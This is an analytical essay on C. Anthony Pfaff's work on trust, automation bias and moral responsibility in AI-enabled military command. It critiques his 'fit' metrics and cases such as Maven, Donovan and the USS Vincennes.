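# C. Anthony Pfaff on human-machine teaming, trust and moral responsibility in AI-enabled warfare

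## Pfaff's work and how he divides command between people and machines

C. Anthony Pfaff is a philosopher and retired US Army colonel who writes about how soldiers and commanders should work with artificial intelligence (AI). He has a master's degree in philosophy from Stanford University, with a concentration in the philosophy of science, and a doctorate in philosophy from Georgetown University. At the US Army War College, he is a research professor and directs both the Strategic Research and Assessment Department and the college's press. The press published his fullest account of AI in command, *Fighting with Data* (2026). The monograph was peer reviewed, though Pfaff directs the press, and he credits an anonymous reviewer in the notes with some of its harder questions. The views in it are his own, not Army policy.

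His main writings on AI, in order, are:

- *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020), an article in the journal *PRISM*, which argues that military AI is not evil in itself but creates moral hazards that the Pentagon has to manage.
- *Trusting AI* (2023), a study with Christopher Lowrance, Bre Washburn and Brett Carey on the knowledge of AI that the Army needs as a profession.
- *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* (2025), a monograph with Christopher Hickey on the use of AI in the shared picture of a battle and the drafting of plans.
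- *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (December 2025), a commentary with Blair Wilcox in the War College's journal, *Parameters*.
- *Fighting with Data* (August 2026), on the design of AI-enabled command systems.
- *From Reliability to Fit* (August 2026).

### Weapons and advisers

The 2020 article deals with two kinds of military AI. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system describes a situation or recommends an action, such as a plan for moving supplies, while a person formally decides. Pfaff discusses them together because both take over part of the decision-making, and both can be involved in decisions about life and death. By 2026 his focus has shifted almost entirely to decision-support systems, especially software for targeting and planning.

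Writers on military AI often sort systems by whether a person is "in the loop" and must approve each action, or "on the loop" and can watch and intervene. Pfaff rarely uses these terms. In 2020 he described the same two arrangements without them, as authorizing every harmful action or monitoring the machine and stopping it. The loop wording appears once in *Fighting with Data*, in a passage on image-classification software, where he thinks a human check can be worth the delay. The terms don't suit what interests him because they describe a person's role in a single decision, whereas an advisory system has already influenced what that person notices, and which explanations seem plausible, before the decision arrives.

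### How a headquarters thinks

Pfaff sets this discussion within mission command, the US Army's approach in which subordinates decide for themselves within the commander's intent. He describes a headquarters that works this way as a case of distributed cognition, in which the group produces knowledge through its people, tools and procedures together, and no one member holds all of it. He takes the idea from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard ship and found that fixing the ship's position depended on the crew, charts and instruments together. Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt give the simpler example of multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper. The person knows the times tables and the order of the steps, but most people also need the paper to keep the intermediate results.

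Philosophers disagree about whether such a system knows anything. Giere and Moffatt say that it produces knowledge that only people can hold. Pfaff finds this view appealing but thinks machine learning complicates it. Nobody in an older headquarters had the whole picture, but people could generally understand how the parts worked, which they often cannot do with a neural network. He therefore wants to judge the whole team by how well it fits its environment, rather than judging the model alone by its accuracy.

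This leads to his central claim about AI, that it redistributes a staff's thinking in addition to speeding it up. Pfaff thinks AI changes what officers' jobs are, not just how quickly they do them. The Army's targeting cycle (decide, detect, deliver, assess) illustrates how.

Without AI, a commander who wants to destroy an enemy's artillery starts with the decide step. The commander states the aim, and the intelligence officer estimates what the enemy has. A working group under the fire support coordinator ranks the targets and matches them to weapons, while a military lawyer checks the result. In the detect step, the intelligence staff sends out sensors. A forward observer sees muzzle flashes and reports them, and the intelligence officer points more sensors at the area. Separate sections go through imagery, radio signals and supply traffic by hand and compare notes in briefings. In the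 deliver step, the commander authorizes a strike once the evidence passes a threshold, and the operations officer directs it. Afterward the staff assesses the damage, and the findings inform the next round of decisions.

With AI, the four steps and the officers remain, but software now sorts the imagery and signals, compares them with earlier reports, and gives the staff a probability that an artillery battery is at a particular spot. Depending on the system, it may also suggest where to look next and which action to take. After the strike, it revises its estimate. The staff spends less time assembling the picture and more time testing it and deciding what it means, what matters in it, and how much risk to accept.

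The opening example of *Fighting with Data* goes further. A model flags a group of armored vehicles as oddly spaced, too far apart for defense and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defenses. They tell the model to search for signals and supply movements that would fit either idea, and it also looks for precedents without being prompted. Analysts working by hand might have dismissed the spacing as noise. It is hard to describe this as a faster version of the old process, because the soldiers and the software develop the hypothesis together.

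Pfaff admits that the older process in his comparison is an "intentional straw man" and that real headquarters have already moved some way beyond it. The comparison therefore shows the direction of the change but not how large it is.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps

On size, Pfaff cites the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. He watched its experiments with AI-enabled targeting over four years and took his title from a phrase its fire support staff used for the experience. He reports that 20 people there did what had taken "significantly more people" in the Iraq War, and he attributes the saving to redistributing mental work.

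His source is Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which includes a staffing comparison that he leaves out. With roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the Iraq War targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. It did so using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that applies image recognition to data from satellites and other sensors, helps soldiers choose targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval.

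Pfaff reports the figures correctly and, if anything, understates them, but it is less certain what they prove. The corps demonstrated its performance in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that build from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a war. Probasco drew on interviews and a visit to one exercise to explain how the corps built Maven, and left out operational details that were unsuitable for publication. Probasco also gives more ordinary reasons for the saving. Maven gave artillery staffs direct access to satellite data that had been hard for them to get, and it replaced a manual chain of requests with a digital one. Both changes would reduce the number of people needed even if no judgment moved to a machine. Pfaff's other main source on the corps is an unpublished monograph by Joseph O'Callaghan, the officer who led Maven's development there,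 so his account relies heavily on people close to the project.

Still, one episode in Probasco's report fits Pfaff's description well. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Monitoring the machine's perception had become part of their job. Maven is also no longer an experiment at one corps. Probasco called its long-term prospects unclear in 2024, but by April 2026 the Pentagon had decided to make it a formal program of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

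### Puzzles and mysteries

Pfaff divides work between people and machines using the distinction between puzzles and mysteries in John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find, such as what type of vehicle this is or which known transmitter sent this signal. More data does not help in the same way with a mystery, such as what an enemy intends or whether a movement is a deception. A mystery may have an answer, but a commander may never be able to tell that he or she has found it. Pfaff therefore has machines compute, classify, predict and match patterns, while people interpret, set priorities and accept responsibility.

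Pfaff's division between human and machine tasks is not clean. He assigns prediction to machines, yet what the enemy will do next is a very good example of a mystery. He also thinks AI is especially valuable for supporting abduction, or reasoning from a surprising observation to its most plausible explanation, which he calls the logic of solving mysteries. He expects generative models to go beyond recognizing a formation of vehicles and infer what it is there to do, which is at least a good part of interpretation.

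Pfaff bases this division on the claim that people excel at forming hypotheses from ambiguous cues and adapting to new situations, abilities that AI can "augment but not replicate". He cites a 2009 book by the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani, which predates large language models, and a January 2026 article in *Tech Times*. As a statement about what machines can produce, the claim does not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which form, test and revise conjectures in mathematics and the sciences.

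Pfaff may mean only that machines reach hypotheses differently from people. He says elsewhere that AI displaces human thinking without mimicking it. But if so, a commander could not use the claim to decide whether a person or a machine should do the work, because the machine's method may produce the better hypothesis.

His own distinction offers a better defense. A proof settles a mathematical conjecture, and an experiment can often settle a scientific one, but nothing comparable settles what an enemy general intends before the commander has to act. A model's success with checkable problems is therefore weak evidence of skill with mysteries. But the same lack of a check makes it hard to show that people are any better at them.

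Pfaff argued in 2020 that a machine cannot care what its output means, and warned of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. This is a stronger reason to keep people in command than a limit on machine imagination, because it does not depend on people being more intelligent than machines. But it does require that people actually exercise command over the machines.

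### Centaurs and minotaurs

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke doubt that people will direct the machines in future teams. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), they challenge the defense analyst Paul Scharre's model of the centaur, in which a human head directs a machine body. They propose the minotaur instead, with an AI for a head and people for a body.

The argument is that armies will automate the work machines do well, and much of that is the work of officers. Machines are good at scheduling, war games and tracking targets, but they struggle to climb stairs, haul a gun into place or ask villagers where the insurgents are. Competition adds pressure, because a force that leaves too many decisions to people may lose to one that does not. No one has to put the machine formally in charge. In the podcast debate *AI* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023), Sparrow describes advice with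 "the moral force of orders", which few people will dare to override. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* points to an existing civilian example, Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms determine what to ship and people follow their directions.

Sparrow and Henschke do not think an AI-led force is plainly bad. If it makes fewer mistakes and loses fewer of its own soldiers, that is a moral argument for it. The argument against it is that a machine cannot stand behind its reasons for sending people to their deaths, and that the soldiers become its tools. Sparrow and Henschke also disagree about how high in the chain of command AI should be. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), Henschke expects AI to make decisions mainly at the strategic level, while Sparrow thinks "Win this war" is the wrong sort of command to give it.

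The idea of the centaur came from chess, where teams of humans and computers once beat either playing alone. Scharre concedes in the debate that this is no longer true and that the human now "just gets in the way". He still defends the centaur on the grounds that people should keep certain tasks even where machines perform them better, because some judgments ought to be human. Pfaff's division is close to this position once the claim about hypotheses no longer holds.

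Pfaff discussed the minotaur article with Henschke in the podcast *The Ethics of Trusting AI* (Pfaff and Henschke 2023), which covers when AI may make command decisions and who is responsible when something goes wrong. In another podcast, *Trusting AI* (Pfaff and Lowrance), he says commanders, staffs and operators must use such systems only if they understand them well enough to be accountable for their output. *Fighting with Data* adds that designers should mark the points at which a person has to intervene, particularly where decisions involve both uncertainty and strategic concerns, and that commanders must learn which decisions to delegate and which to keep.

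These requirements are sensible, but they do not rule out minotaur teams. Sparrow and Henschke can accept that an army could keep people in charge and still expect it to be at a disadvantage against armies that do not. Mission command makes the problem worse because it is meant to let subordinates decide for themselves. Pfaff quotes the doctrine on this point, but then uses the term for battle command in general, and his account of targeting follows seven roles in a headquarters. A junior officer who receives a machine-ranked list of targets, backed by the commander's authority, may be in a minotaur team even if the commander is not.

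The pace the Army wants is also a problem. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target to interpret the machine's picture and sometimes reject it.

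## When a commander should trust a machine's recommendation

Someone with 72 seconds for each target cannot reconstruct the basis for the machine's recommendation from the raw data, so the staff has to decide beforehand how far to rely on the system and on what grounds.

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude, an expectation about how someone or something will serve his or her goals. Trustworthiness depends on the properties of the thing itself, which Pfaff describes as the properties that lead to trust. This definition is too broad, because a confident tone or a polished display can also lead to trust. His argument needs a stricter definition, in which a trustworthy system has properties that justify relying on it.

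### Reliabilism

Pfaff thinks the military mostly looks for that justification in reliabilism, the view that a system's output deserves belief if tests and experience show that the system is accurate. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works, so the idea appeals to people who use neural networks.

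Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted the idea to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. They list four sources of evidence, which Pfaff calls indicators:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the software correctly implements the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with the world.
- **Robustness.** Durán and Formanek mean that models built in substantially different ways agree on a result, so that it is unlikely to be an accident of one model. Pfaff uses the word more loosely, for a model's ability to match the world in varied circumstances.
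- **A record of success and failure.** This includes the conditions under which the system failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the assumptions behind the model are adequate. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence on its own, because an expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic.

They also want reasons to think the checks themselves are reliable. For instance, a validation test against plywood tanks would give little evidence of how a system performs against real ones.

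Pfaff accepts this approach for a classifier that identifies tanks. An operator can go back to the sensor data to see whether the object was a tank. With enough of these checks, engineers can calculate an error rate and retrain the model if it is too high.

### Huskies and wolves

A classifier can be right for the wrong reason. Pfaff's example is a program that was very good at telling huskies from wolves, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared behind the huskies and not the wolves. He cites a 2019 blog post by the translation company Unbabel, and the original experiment differed from this account.

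In that experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a simple classifier to be flawed. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more images, the classifier labelled an image "wolf" whenever it contained snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers never presented the classifier as reliable, because they were testing whether people would notice that it was a bad one.

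The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, including mistakes on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them the same images with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around a single case and highlights the parts of the image that mattered most. Afterward, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

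The students' trust in the classifier changed after they saw the explanations, though the classifier was equally untrustworthy throughout. The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from seeing the images a second time.

Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues supports Pfaff's point better. They compared two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from those about atheism. On held-out posts from the collection used for training, the first scored 94.0 percent and the second 88.6 percent. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3 percent and the second 69.0 percent. The first had learned from clues such as authors' names and message headers, many of which the researchers had removed before training the second. Anyone choosing by the original test score would have picked the worse classifier.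 But a better validation test exposed the problem, so a reliabilist can take this as a warning about bad tests.

### Plans and intentions

Pfaff's main objection concerns systems that propose plans or predict an enemy's intentions, tasks that are mysteries rather than puzzles. A commander cannot judge such advice by its outcome, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff adds that past performance offers little assurance in new situations, and that an output can be true without being useful.

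This is right about a single plan, but reliabilism judges the process that produces the plans. A good poker player loses many hands and still comes out ahead over a year. If one system's plans beat another's across several hundred varied war games, luck would be unlikely to explain the difference. Many predictions of intent can also be scored, such as whether a brigade will attack within 48 hours. Some cannot, because if the defender responds to a warning by sending reinforcements and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented the attack.

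The more serious problem is a shortage of evidence. Armies fight few wars, those wars differ, and enemies change their behavior after seeing what worked. War games can supply more cases, but they help only if the simulated enemy behaves enough like the real one. I take Pfaff's objection to show that evidence of a planning system's reliability will usually be weak, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make reliability the wrong thing to look for.

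### The Donovan war game

Pfaff's best example of a planning system going wrong came from ordinary testing. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a weeklong classified war game in late May 2025, in which the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership tried Donovan, a generative AI tool from Scale AI. When users asked for movement times, Donovan guessed from its data instead of calculating them. It also lacked geospatial reasoning, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It retained earlier rounds only if users managed its memory, so it learned little from working with them.

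The vendor had trouble fixing these faults. The government experiment that paid for the licenses could not fund further development, and Donovan's performance did not improve.

These results cover one product in May 2025. The best current models can compute, although Pfaff still wrote in August 2026 that most such systems cannot. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run its own code, got 98 percent right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without internet access, it got 92 percent. Calculating a table of march times is much easier than solving these problems. However, the problems did not involve reading maps or planning routes, so the results are less relevant to Donovan's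 geospatial weakness.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that physicists get to a calculation with a checkable answer only late in their work, after they have built a theory and found the right question to ask of it. Military planning is similar. A planner can calculate how long a brigade needs to reach a river crossing, but not whether the enemy wants it to cross there. Better arithmetic would have improved Donovan's movement tables, but it would not have answered Pfaff's question about plans.

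A later war game, in which the Army's Command and General Staff College used AI with novice planners in November 2025, had better results. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the planners produced more and applied doctrine more deeply. That is encouraging for a school, but a plan can follow doctrine closely and still fail.

### Inference to the best explanation

Pfaff thinks that planning depends on abduction, a kind of reasoning that ordinary reliability tests do not capture. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. Induction generalizes from past cases. For example, these vehicles attacked every time they formed a V, so they will attack now that they have formed one. Abduction, also called inference to the best explanation, starts with a surprising observation and infers the most plausible available explanation. In Pfaff's example, some vehicles are unusually far apart,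 and dispersed vehicles are harder to detect, so perhaps they are trying to avoid detection.

The conclusion is a hypothesis to test. Pfaff calls this reasoning "ignorance preserving" because the best explanation on the list may be wrong, and the list may not include the right one.

In war, the enemy may be trying to make the wrong explanation look best, a difficulty Pfaff says little about. A good feint provides evidence for a false hypothesis, so a system that excels at finding the most plausible explanation could, in principle, be easier to fool than one that misses half the clues.

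### Fit and its 13 metrics

Pfaff's alternative is fit, his measure of how well a whole human-machine team perceives, explains and adapts to the environment it fights in. It has three parts:

| Part of fit | What it assesses | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Whether the team has an accurate and usable picture | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; anomaly and trend detection; uncertainty representation; intelligibility |
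| Inference | Whether its explanations are good enough to act on | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; action-guiding value |
| Output and adaptation | Whether its decisions are good and improve with feedback | Output quality; feedback responsiveness; reassessment capacity |

Pfaff does not score the oddly spaced armored vehicles from his opening example, but the metrics would apply roughly as follows.

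**Representation.** Fidelity means accuracy at the right level of detail, so the display has to show the spacing without obscuring it by plotting every truck in the valley. The system also has to flag the spacing as unusual and show how uncertain its assessment is, including whether the formation is unlike anything in its training data. Intelligibility means that the staff understands the situation better as a result. Efficiency and survivability matter because collecting data uses power and can give off signals the enemy detects.

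For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, a standard measure in machine learning. Suppose there are 100 real anomalies, and a model finds 90 of them while raising 30 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 90/120, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of real anomalies that it finds, is 90/100, or 0.90. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

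This is useful for comparing two detectors, but it says nothing about why the vehicles dispersed.

To draw an inference, the staff might list four hypotheses: the formation is a feint, it is protecting air defenses, it is avoiding detection, or its spacing is only the result of bad ground. Plausibility is how well each hypothesis accounts for the evidence. If sensors pick up an air-defense radar nearby, the second becomes more plausible. Coherence is whether a hypothesis is consistent with itself and with what else the staff knows, so the second would be less coherent if intelligence placed all of the enemy's air defenses elsewhere. Contextual fit depends on whether a hypothesis is based on the factors that matter in this battle rather than on an old correlation. Action-guiding value depends on whether the result meets the commander's threshold for acting, which should be lower for sending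 a drone than for bombing the valley.

**Output and adaptation.** Suppose the commander keeps helicopters away and sends a drone, which finds only decoys. Output quality covers whether the decision was appropriate, correct and timely, and whether it did more for the mission than the alternatives would have. Feedback responsiveness is how well the staff and the model update their assessment after this discovery. Reassessment capacity is their ability to reconsider the options, and perhaps the goal. The staff would then score all the measures again in the next cycle and track the trend.

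### Problems with scoring fit

Pfaff suggests that an evaluation "could include" these metrics, but he gives no common scale, weights or passing mark and reports no field trial of them. He does discuss an older evaluation of the Commander Support Environment, a set of tools that combined sensor data with field reports. Its evaluators proposed eight criteria for a good decision, but found them of little use unless they knew the context and the reasons behind each decision.

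*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, suggests a more practical way to collect evidence. It examined human decision-making with a high-fidelity replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Unlike in a battle, researchers using a replica can put many teams through the same situation and know the right answer in advance.

Staffs could score much of representation and inference before they know the outcome, but Pfaff concedes that they cannot fully assess output quality until after the decision is executed. He treats output that led to good decisions as clear evidence of good fit, yet his own objection to reliabilism is that a plan can succeed because of a spurious correlation. Staffs also cannot observe what the rejected alternatives would have achieved.

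Watching the scores over many cycles would help, but the commander would then be relying on a track record. Pfaff's comparison with predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive, also relies on a success rate, one established when predators that catch too little starve.

The people who score the hypotheses are another weak point. Pfaff wants them to rate how plausible each hypothesis is, and he also wants "cognitive resonance", which the researchers who proposed it define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. If a commander is sure that the vehicles are a feint, a system that agrees with him will have high cognitive resonance. Pfaff warns that relying on experience can reinforce people's biases, but these two measures could do the same. Having several people score the hypotheses separately, before they see the model's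 preference or the commander's, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### What a reliabilist would reply

A reliabilist could also object that Pfaff rejects a weaker view than the one he cites. Pfaff describes reliabilism as trust based on past performance, citing *Beyond transparency* by Durán (2025), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. But Durán says there that reliability is a propensity to give the right results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record.

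Durán also denies that accuracy is enough. His example is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and noncriminals with about 95 percent accuracy. He considers it unreliable because it had no connection to what researchers know about crime. In this later work, he groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, the use of scientific and expert knowledge, and scrutiny by the relevant community through debate, testing and replication.

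He allows that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. This dependence on place is very close to what Pfaff means by fitting an environment. Durán's idea of truth also covers plans, since an output only has to be adequate for its purpose.

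I think this answers Pfaff's claim that reliabilism looks only at outputs. That leaves his proposal about what to evaluate. Durán focuses on the algorithm and its outputs, whereas Pfaff also wants to assess the commander and staff, and a reliable model can still be part of a bad team if the staff misunderstands its outputs. Durán's kind of scrutiny also takes time. Scientists could debate and test an AI-suggested COVID-19 drug over many months, and an army can examine a planning system in the same way before a war, but not while deciding whether to act on a particular plan. Neither philosopher says how to weigh conflicting evidence, and Durán admits this.

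### Advice no one can explain

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, consider a commander who receives a plan that looks wrong and that nobody can explain. Their example is Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Grant left his supply lines and marched between two enemy forces, against the military thinking of the time. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster, but Grant took the city. Hill and Blair expect the most creative machine advice to be the hardest to understand. They also doubt that explanations will help, because a system may produce a reassuring explanation that has little to do with its computation.

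The husky experiment is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Explanations helped the students because they already knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf, but nobody knows as well what the right reasons for an unprecedented campaign would be.

Hill and Blair propose checking AI systems against one another, much as artillery units calculate firing data independently before they shoot. If several independently developed systems make the same recommendation, it goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate why. This resembles robustness in Durán and Formanek's sense, and it has the advantage of working before anyone knows the outcome.

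However, agreement between systems is a reason to trust them only if they are independent. Several classifiers trained on the same photos of wolves in snow would agree with one another and all be wrong. The artillery comparison is also too favorable, because firing data has a right answer and an observer can see where the first shell lands, while a commander can't test a campaign plan with a ranging shot.

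The method would also work against unconventional plans like Grant's. If four systems recommended a conventional approach to Vicksburg and a fifth recommended his, the consensus check would hold back the plan that Hill and Blair want commanders to be able to accept. The disagreement would bring in a human reviewer, who may well share Sherman's training and objections. Pfaff's coherence metric has the same weakness because it favors hypotheses that agree with existing doctrine.

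Sherman went along with Grant's plan because he knew and trusted him, a reason closer to reliabilism than to either proposal. Pfaff allows that Vicksburg may have been a gamble made under political pressure, and one victory is not enough to tell whether it was. A commander given a strange plan by a machine would benefit most from knowing how often the system's earlier strange plans worked when someone played them out.

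## Automation bias and the knowledge needed to resist it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Even a commander who knows a system's record well can show this bias. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

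Automation bias occurs when an operator has evidence against a system's output, or could easily get it, and gives it too little weight because of that output. A bad outcome does not prove automation bias. If a classifier labels a truck as a tank, the system has made an error, but an operator who accepts the label may still be justified in relying on it, provided the system has a good record in similar conditions and nothing else suggests a mistake. Diagnosing the bias therefore requires knowing what the operator knew at the time.

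Pfaff attributes automation bias to the complexity of the machine's reasoning, the pressure to act and the wish to shed responsibility. Operators who cannot follow the reasoning have little basis for challenging it, and in combat they have little time to do so. Deferring to the machine also lets them avoid some of the blame for acting or failing to act. Pfaff thinks that people in these conditions take a machine's judgment as fact. An aircraft's approach toward a ship may be a fact, but calling the aircraft an enemy is a judgment, and a screen can display both in the same way.

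These causes call for different remedies. Clearer explanations might help a confused operator but would do little for one who defers because it is safer for their career. Pfaff does not try to separate the causes, and his examples do not separate them.

### A dangerous road in Iraq

Some US units in Iraq used a decision-support system that drew on reports of attacks and other incidents to choose the safest routes for convoys. In one case, it recommended a road where a convoy was then attacked and American soldiers died. The road had earlier been rated one of the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it. As a result, there were no recent attacks to record, and the road looked safe.

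Suppose insurgents attack 10 of the 100 convoys that use a road in March, and no convoys use it in April. A tool that ranks roads by their number of recent attacks will mistakenly move this one from the bottom of its list of safe roads to the top. A tool that divides attacks by convoys can't calculate a rate for April, and could report that it has no recent data.

It is less clear whether the operators were biased. Pfaff relies on a 2017 interview with Colonel James Boggess and does not say whether the people who chose the route knew its old rating. If they knew it and followed the tool anyway, they showed automation bias. If they arrived after the convoys had abandoned the road, they may have had no contrary evidence to ignore, and the failure was that the unit had lost its earlier knowledge of the road. Pfaff introduces the case to ask when an operator can reasonably trust a system, and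 it illustrates that question better than it illustrates automation bias.

### USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Pfaff presents this as a leading example of automation bias. In his account, the ship's Aegis air-defense system registered the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter, although its path and radio signature were consistent with a civilian flight, and the crew trusted the computer over the data. Pfaff and colleagues gave nearly the same account in 2023, and both draw on P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* and a 1993 article by David Evans.

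The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty in 1988, concluded almost the opposite, that Aegis had worked as designed and the crew had misread largely correct data. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending toward them. The recordings also showed a civilian transponder code, but a crew member reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected that aircraft might join the attack. Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

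A crew that deferred to Aegis's altitude readings would have had a strong reason to hold fire. The case is therefore a poor example of automation bias, and it counts against the assumption that adding a human check makes a system safer.

Part of Pfaff's explanation is correct, because people did come to treat a judgment as a fact. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, others treated the label as settled and interpreted later information to fit it. But a person made that initial judgment. The machine contributed through its displays, which made operators compare successive altitude readings to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This is hard to do in the middle of a gunfight, which is a reason to test displays under stress as well as testing whether their data is accurate.

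### The Korean study

Pfaff also cites a study by Hyun-Ku Lee and Hangjung Zo of group decision-support systems in the South Korean military. In 2020, Pfaff reported that institutional pressure, mature information technology and support from top management most influenced the assimilation of these systems. The quality of the information had no significant effect.

Assimilation is the extent to which an organization adopts a system and works it into its routines. When Pfaff and colleagues returned to the study in 2023, they described it as a study of "feelings of trust" and replaced information quality with machine performance. They concluded that trust can emerge independently of a machine's reliability. The result Pfaff first reported does not show this. A soldier may use a system every day because a general requires it, without trusting it. The lack of a significant effect also does not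 show that quality is irrelevant, particularly if the systems in the study were of similar quality.

Pfaff took the finding from a chapter by Boggess, the officer who was also his source for the convoy case. The study is still useful as a warning about institutions. If pressure from above determines whether a staff uses a tool, widespread use is not evidence that the tool is good.

### When a better machine makes a worse team

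In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff discusses a stronger argument from *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by John Zerilli and colleagues. They describe four human limits that make AI harder to control. People may be too slow to follow what a system is doing. Their attention fades when they only watch a display. Their skills decay when they stop using them, and they tend to trust a system that is usually right even when they know it sometimes fails. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures keep people alert.

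A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose three machines each make 1,000 recommendations, and the staff checks the better machines less carefully.

| Machine | Machine's errors | Share the staff catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| Best | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The better machine makes fewer than a third as many errors as the older one, but together with its staff it makes more errors than the older machine and its staff did. The upgrade would be worthwhile only if the staff caught more than a third of the new machine's errors. The best machine avoids this problem because it makes fewer errors alone than the older machine and its alert staff made together.

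Pfaff goes too far, then, when he says that the whole system becomes more error-prone as AI becomes more capable. This happens only if people's attention falls faster than the machine improves, and a good enough machine will lead to fewer errors overall even if nobody is watching. Better machines also have an advantage that the table leaves out, because a staff that trusts them will less often overrule a correct recommendation.

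The argument is even stronger in war, because an enemy can cause errors deliberately. Pfaff and colleagues expect AI systems to be under constant attack, and cite a small piece of tape that made self-driving cars read a stop sign as a 60-mile-per-hour speed limit. Suppose an enemy's deception raises the best machine's errors from 10 to 200. If its staff has stopped checking, all 200 remain. If the older machine also made 200 errors and its alert staff still caught 80 percent, 40 would remain. A machine's average accuracy in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to which team will do better under attack.

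The loss of skill also makes it harder to remove the AI and return to a human process, which Pfaff and colleagues advise commanders to prepare to do if the system performs badly. A staff that has not compared imagery and radio signals by hand for three years may not be able to do it well. Pfaff likens such traps to the experience of the Natufians, who hunted the largest male gazelles. Each hunt succeeded, but the smaller males that were left produced smaller offspring, and eventually the herd no longer provided enough meat. Regular exercises without the software would be an inexpensive way to keep the skill.

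### Corroboration and warnings

In 2020, Pfaff proposed a "principle of conservatism", under which operators should trust a machine's uncorroborated output only when the mission requires it. The principle would have been easy to apply in Iraq, where a planner could have asked why nobody used the road. It is harder to apply in a cell that handles a thousand targets an hour, because almost any check can seem to endanger the mission. It would restrain people more if commanders decided before an operation which outputs always need a second source.

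He also wanted systems whose outputs at least the operator could explain. Pfaff and colleagues later suggested that explainability probably matters more than accuracy in targeting, because it lets commanders judge risk. They propose that a classifier highlight the parts of an image that raised or lowered its confidence. They also concede that operators with an explainable model may focus on its output and miss how that output affects the rest of the process. A system may correctly explain why it identified a group of tanks but be unable to determine what the tanks are there to do.

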